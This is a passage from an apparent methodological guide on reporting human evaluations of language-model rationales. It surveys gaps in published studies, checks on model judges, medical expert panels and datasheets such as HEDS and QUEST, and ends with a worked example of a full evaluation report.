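| The answer is correct | No | An answer key, or experts who answer before reading |
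| It helps people decide | No | Decisions made with and without it |
| It helps people know when to trust the model | No | How often they accept right and wrong answers |
| The model used the reasons it gives | No | Changes to the question or the reasoning |

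## What published studies report and leave out

To judge a panel's scores, readers need to know who the raters were, what question they answered and how many of them scored each rationale. Papers often leave out at least one of these.

### Details that nobody kept

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) looked for human evaluations to repeat and found much information missing. They searched the ACL conference and its associated journal for papers from 2018 to 2022 containing the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177. They then removed 61, including papers that only discussed human evaluation, would cost more than $2,000 to repeat, or used highly specialised raters such as doctors.

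The number of participants was unclear in 59 of the remaining 116 papers, the type of participant in 37, and the number of judgements in 15. Fewer than 5% of the studies could have been repeated from public information alone.

The team emailed authors about all 116 papers and received replies for 45. The replies for 20 of these gave enough information to continue. After further rounds of questions, the team had complete details for experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116. Authors who replied but couldn't help most often said that they had since left their post, usually as a graduate student, and had not kept the files.

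The 13% therefore depends on authors' record-keeping and willingness to answer emails, as well as on what papers print. It may not apply to panels of doctors or lawyers, because the team excluded studies with such specialised raters. Of the 28 experiments in the 20 papers whose authors helped, none gave raters an explicit training session and only one included a practice session.

Earlier surveys had found similar gaps. Howcroft and colleagues reported in 2020 that papers used more than 200 names for aspects of quality. In a review by Amidei and colleagues, only 18% of papers reported agreement between raters. Readers of the other 82% couldn't tell from an average score whether the panel was divided.

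### How papers name criteria and check model judges

The number of names for criteria has kept growing. In their 2026 survey of text-generation papers, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues collected 7,418 distinct names, apparently from a wider set of about 8,000 papers. This total overstates the variety because it counts "fluency" and "Fluency" as two names and includes criteria for model judges.

The researchers used a language model to sort the names into QCET's standard criteria. For human evaluation, the most common criteria were fluency (806 papers), relevance to the input (805) and factual truth (778). Coherence was fifth, with 630 papers. The model placed "logical coherence" under coherence and "logical consistency" under internal consistency.

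The model received only the criteria's names, not their definitions, so a paper that used "logical coherence" to mean freedom from contradictions would still count under coherence. The totals are good evidence of which words researchers use, but weaker evidence of what their raters judged.

The survey also reports how often researchers compare a model judge's scores with people's. Its two figures, "fewer than 8%" and 16%, are shares of different groups of papers. The table shows the results for the 679 papers that used a model judge.

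| Evaluation | Papers | Share of papers with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge compared with human ratings | 254 | 37% |
| Judge and human ratings, no comparison | 179 | 26% |
| Judge only | 246 | 36% |

The "fewer than 8%" figure comes from the 254 papers in the first row, which are 7.6% of the 3,334 papers in the main analysis. Most of those 3,334 papers used no judge, so 37% is a better measure of how often researchers check the judges they use.

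The 16% is a share of all papers published in 2025. 46% of those papers used a judge, so about 35% of the papers that used one checked it. This is close to the figure for the whole period, so researchers do not seem to have become much less careful. Unchecked judges have become more common mainly because far more papers use judges.

In about 137 of the 179 papers in the second row, people and the judge had scored at least one criterion in common, so the researchers already had the data and could easily have made the missing comparison. For some papers in the third row, the researchers may have relied on a judge that others had tested, which is reasonable if the earlier test used similar texts and the same criterion.

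These counts are approximate. A language model decided whether each paper contained a comparison, and it matched human annotators on 89% of a sample of 90 papers. Two human annotators gave the same answer for only 76% of the papers.

Using an automated judge without checking it against human raters is a particular concern for rationales. In 70 papers that people read closely, the median correlation between automated judges and human raters was about 0.4 or lower for coherence.

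### Panels that rate medical answers

The best recent evidence on expert panels comes from health research. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025. People in these studies rated answers to health questions and related texts, such as treatment suggestions, rather than rationales. Most of the studies used small panels.

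| Size of panel | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 22 | 31% |
| Three to five | 25 | 35% |
| Six or more | 21 | 30% |
| Not classified | 3 | 4% |

In 51 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Five-point scales were the most common format, used in 24 studies, and another 23 used a rubric the researchers wrote themselves.

Only five studies did not define their criteria, fewer than the older surveys of language technology might suggest. But the definitions often conflicted. The reviewers had to classify "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on how a study defined it.

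The reviewers also found raters who were poorly suited to their criteria, such as clinicians who judged whether answers were understandable or empathetic. The review's tables list 27 studies that rated how understandable the answers were, and in 20 of these all the raters were clinicians. Six of the 20 were about clinical work, where clinicians may be the intended readers. The other 14 were about information for patients and the public, who would have been better judges of clarity.

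According to the same tables, only eight of the 71 studies rated internal consistency or structural coherence, the two qualities in the review closest to logical coherence. The review is therefore better evidence about the size and membership of expert panels than about how experts assess arguments.

An earlier review, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024), examined blinding in 142 studies. In 41 of them (29%), the raters did not know whether a person or a model had written each text. In 20 (14%) they did know, and 80 (56%) did not report this. Some of those 80 may not have needed blinding, since a study that rates only ChatGPT's answers has only one source, but readers still need to know what the raters were told.

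Tam and colleagues also found that studies of models that support clinical decisions, where mistakes could do the most harm, had a median of two raters, the lowest of any major type of application. The reviewers suggest this is because suitable experts for this work are scarcer and more expensive.

### Forms and checklists

Researchers have several tools for recording these details. The most thorough is the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), whose current version Belz and Thomson (2025) describe in *HEDS 3.0*. It has 41 questions about the experiment and 21 more for each criterion, so the tenancy researchers would have to answer 104. The questions cover the study's resources, the systems, the sample and raters, the criteria, and ethics.

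Many conferences have shorter checklists. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) notes that these deal mainly with computation, data and the risks of the research. However, the Responsible NLP checklist of ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review system shared by several language-technology conferences, also has questions about human participants. The table compares this checklist with HEDS.

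| Detail | HEDS 3.0 | ACL Rolling Review checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Method, and whether the researchers knew any raters or took part themselves | Method |
| Pay | Money, another reward or nothing | Payment, and whether it was adequate for the participants |
| Instructions | Exact question and definition for each criterion | Full text |
| Training | Any training or practice | No separate question |
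| Consent and ethics | Ethics committee and personal data | Consent and ethics review |
| Agreement | Method and result for each criterion | No question |
| Exclusions | Quality checks and excluded raters or ratings | No question |
| Blinding | No direct question | No question |
| Ratings per item | No direct question | No question |

Even a researcher who completed both could leave out the hourly rate, the blinding and the number of people who scored each rationale. HEDS has a question about where readers can find the study's resources, but "No resources shared" is an acceptable answer.

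Tam and colleagues developed QUEST, a guide to planning and running evaluations of medical language models. It groups 17 qualities under five headings: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression, safety, and trust. For clinical uses, it recommends six raters and at least 130 outputs. For medical education and research, it recommends four raters, with 100 outputs for uses such as education. The output counts come from the upper end of the range used in earlier studies, not from a power calculation.

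Under QUEST, experts discuss their differences after the first ratings, revise the guidelines, retrain the raters and repeat the evaluation until they reach consensus, for instance a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.7. The final kappa partly reflects the decision to keep going until it was high enough, so researchers who follow QUEST should also report agreement from the first independent round. Because of the kappa paradox, a panel that finds nearly every text acceptable may never reach 0.7.

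Tam and colleagues point out that older guidelines for medical AI, such as those for clinical trials and imaging, set no standards for people who rate language models' output. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 reporting guideline for medical studies of language models, partly fills this gap. When an outcome depends on subjective assessment, the guideline requires studies to describe the assessors' qualifications and instructions and to report a measure of their agreement. CHART, also from 2025, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. The health review can't show whether these guidelines work, because 38 of its 71 studies appeared before 2025.

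#### Who uses the forms

Almost all early use of HEDS came from one group of researchers. Shimorina and Belz report that everyone in a 2021 exercise on repeating experiments completed the first version, as did the original researchers, but that it was completed only three times outside the exercise. In 2025, Belz and Thomson still gave later rounds of the exercise as the main example of its use, and described complete sharing of details about human evaluations as "practically unheard of".

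Conferences can get a checklist used much more widely by making it part of submission. But a "yes" to the question about instructions doesn't show whether the paper includes the full form or a one-line summary, so reviewers have to check the paper.

How often studies disclose raters' pay is unclear, since the two health reviews and the 2026 survey of text-generation papers give no figure. Disclosure can also be incomplete. Feng and colleagues, for example, reported a fee but not how long the work took, and HEDS would not have required either number.

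### Whether long forms are worth the trouble

Shimorina and Belz accept that completing HEDS takes considerable time. They observe that researchers have little incentive to do it, since they can finish their study without it and the benefits go mainly to people who build on the work later. Shimorina and Belz planned a shorter version that would take half the effort. For a study with three criteria, the main form has since grown from 80 questions to 104, largely because Belz and Thomson split questions that had covered several things at once.

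At two minutes per answer, the tenancy researchers would need about three and a half hours to fill in the form. This is substantial, but the lawyers will spend 20 hours rating, and many answers would be the same for all three criteria. Belz and Thomson also say that filling in the form gets much quicker with practice.

Waiting to save a study's records can also mean losing them. The researchers who could no longer help Belz's team would have needed only a few minutes to save the rating form and scores when they finished the study.

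A shorter form can work if it keeps the right questions. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) selects 20 questions from the first version of HEDS and notes that researchers can answer most of the full form before the study begins. The 20 questions cover the raters' background and training, what they see while rating, and how researchers process their responses. They include no specific question about pay or agreement between raters, both of which papers often omit.

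A poorly designed study can still have a complete form. The tenancy researchers could answer all 104 questions truthfully after hiring three lawyers from one firm and asking them to rate "logical coherence" without a definition. HEDS includes wording for this case, "no definition given". Readers would know about the problem, but the scores would be no better. Neither HEDS paper tests whether completing the form leads researchers to design better studies.

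A reporting checklist is more likely to help if researchers complete it before recruiting anyone, because after the study they can only document what went wrong. A researcher who has to enter the definition of coherence can still write one before recruitment, and one who has to describe the exclusion rules can settle them before seeing any scores.

Forms can also be inaccurate, because authors can't record programming errors they haven't noticed, such as those Thomson and colleagues found. Readers can find some of these errors if they have the individual scores, the rationales and the code. Researchers with only an hour to spare should probably publish those files and the rating form before starting a long datasheet.

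### Rewriting a typical account

Suppose that the tenancy researchers describe their evaluation in two sentences:

> Three domain experts rated 100 rationales for comprehension, relevance and logical coherence on a five-point scale. Model A scored higher than model B on coherence (3.9 against 3.6), and agreement was good (ICC = 0.77).

A complete account, with invented details and results, might read as follows:

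> We emailed 40 housing solicitors from a public directory for England. Nine replied, all with at least five years' experience, and we chose three at random from different firms. None had worked with us or with either model's developer. We paid each lawyer $60 an hour for 7 hours 40 minutes, including an hour of training. All three gave written consent, and our university's ethics committee approved the study. From our collection of 600 questions, we removed 40 about Scottish law, drew 50 of the rest at random and took both models' rationales for each. In training, the lawyers scored ten other rationales alone and then discussed their differences. During the study they worked alone, and each saw the rationales in a different random order. They knew that language models had written the rationales, but not which model had written each one. Every lawyer scored every rationale once, from 1 to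 5, on three questions: "How easily could a tenant without legal training follow this?" (comprehension), "How much of the rationale bears on the question?" (relevance) and "How far do the conclusions follow from the stated reasons?" (logical coherence). The appendix reproduces the form, with a description of each score. The lawyers could answer "cannot judge", but none did. We excluded no lawyers, rationales or scores, so the analysis uses all 900. We chose coherence as the main criterion before rating began. Its intraclass correlation (two-way random effects, absolute agreement) was 0.53 for a single lawyer (95% interval 0.40 to 0.65) and 0.77 for the mean of three (0.67 to 0.85). Model A averaged 3.9 and model B 3.6. The 95% interval for A's lead is 0.02 to 0.58 for these lawyers on similar questions. The three lawyers put A ahead by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 points, which gives an interval of −0.20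 to 0.80 for other lawyers on these questions. The appendix reports the other two criteria. We have published the rationales, our analysis code and every individual score, with a code for the lawyer and the score's place in the rating order.

The short version is accurate but could easily mislead. It omits that the ICC of 0.77 is for the average of three lawyers' ratings. It also omits that another panel could plausibly prefer model B, so model A's lead looks more secure than it is. The longer version also shows that the lawyers had to guess what tenants would understand, which is a weakness in the design.

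The full account takes about a page and can go in an appendix. If the main text has room for only one more sentence, the most useful addition is probably each lawyer's separate result, which shows readers how far the finding depends on one person.

Readers who have the individual scores can also recalculate agreement with a different coefficient, find the rationales that divided the panel, or check whether one lawyer gave almost everything a 4. Publishing the scores carries a small risk for the raters. If a paper gives the specialty, city and years in practice of each of three lawyers, colleagues may recognise one of them and see which rationales that lawyer misjudged. Researchers should leave out personal details that readers don't need and, before rating begins, ask the raters for consent to publish their scores.
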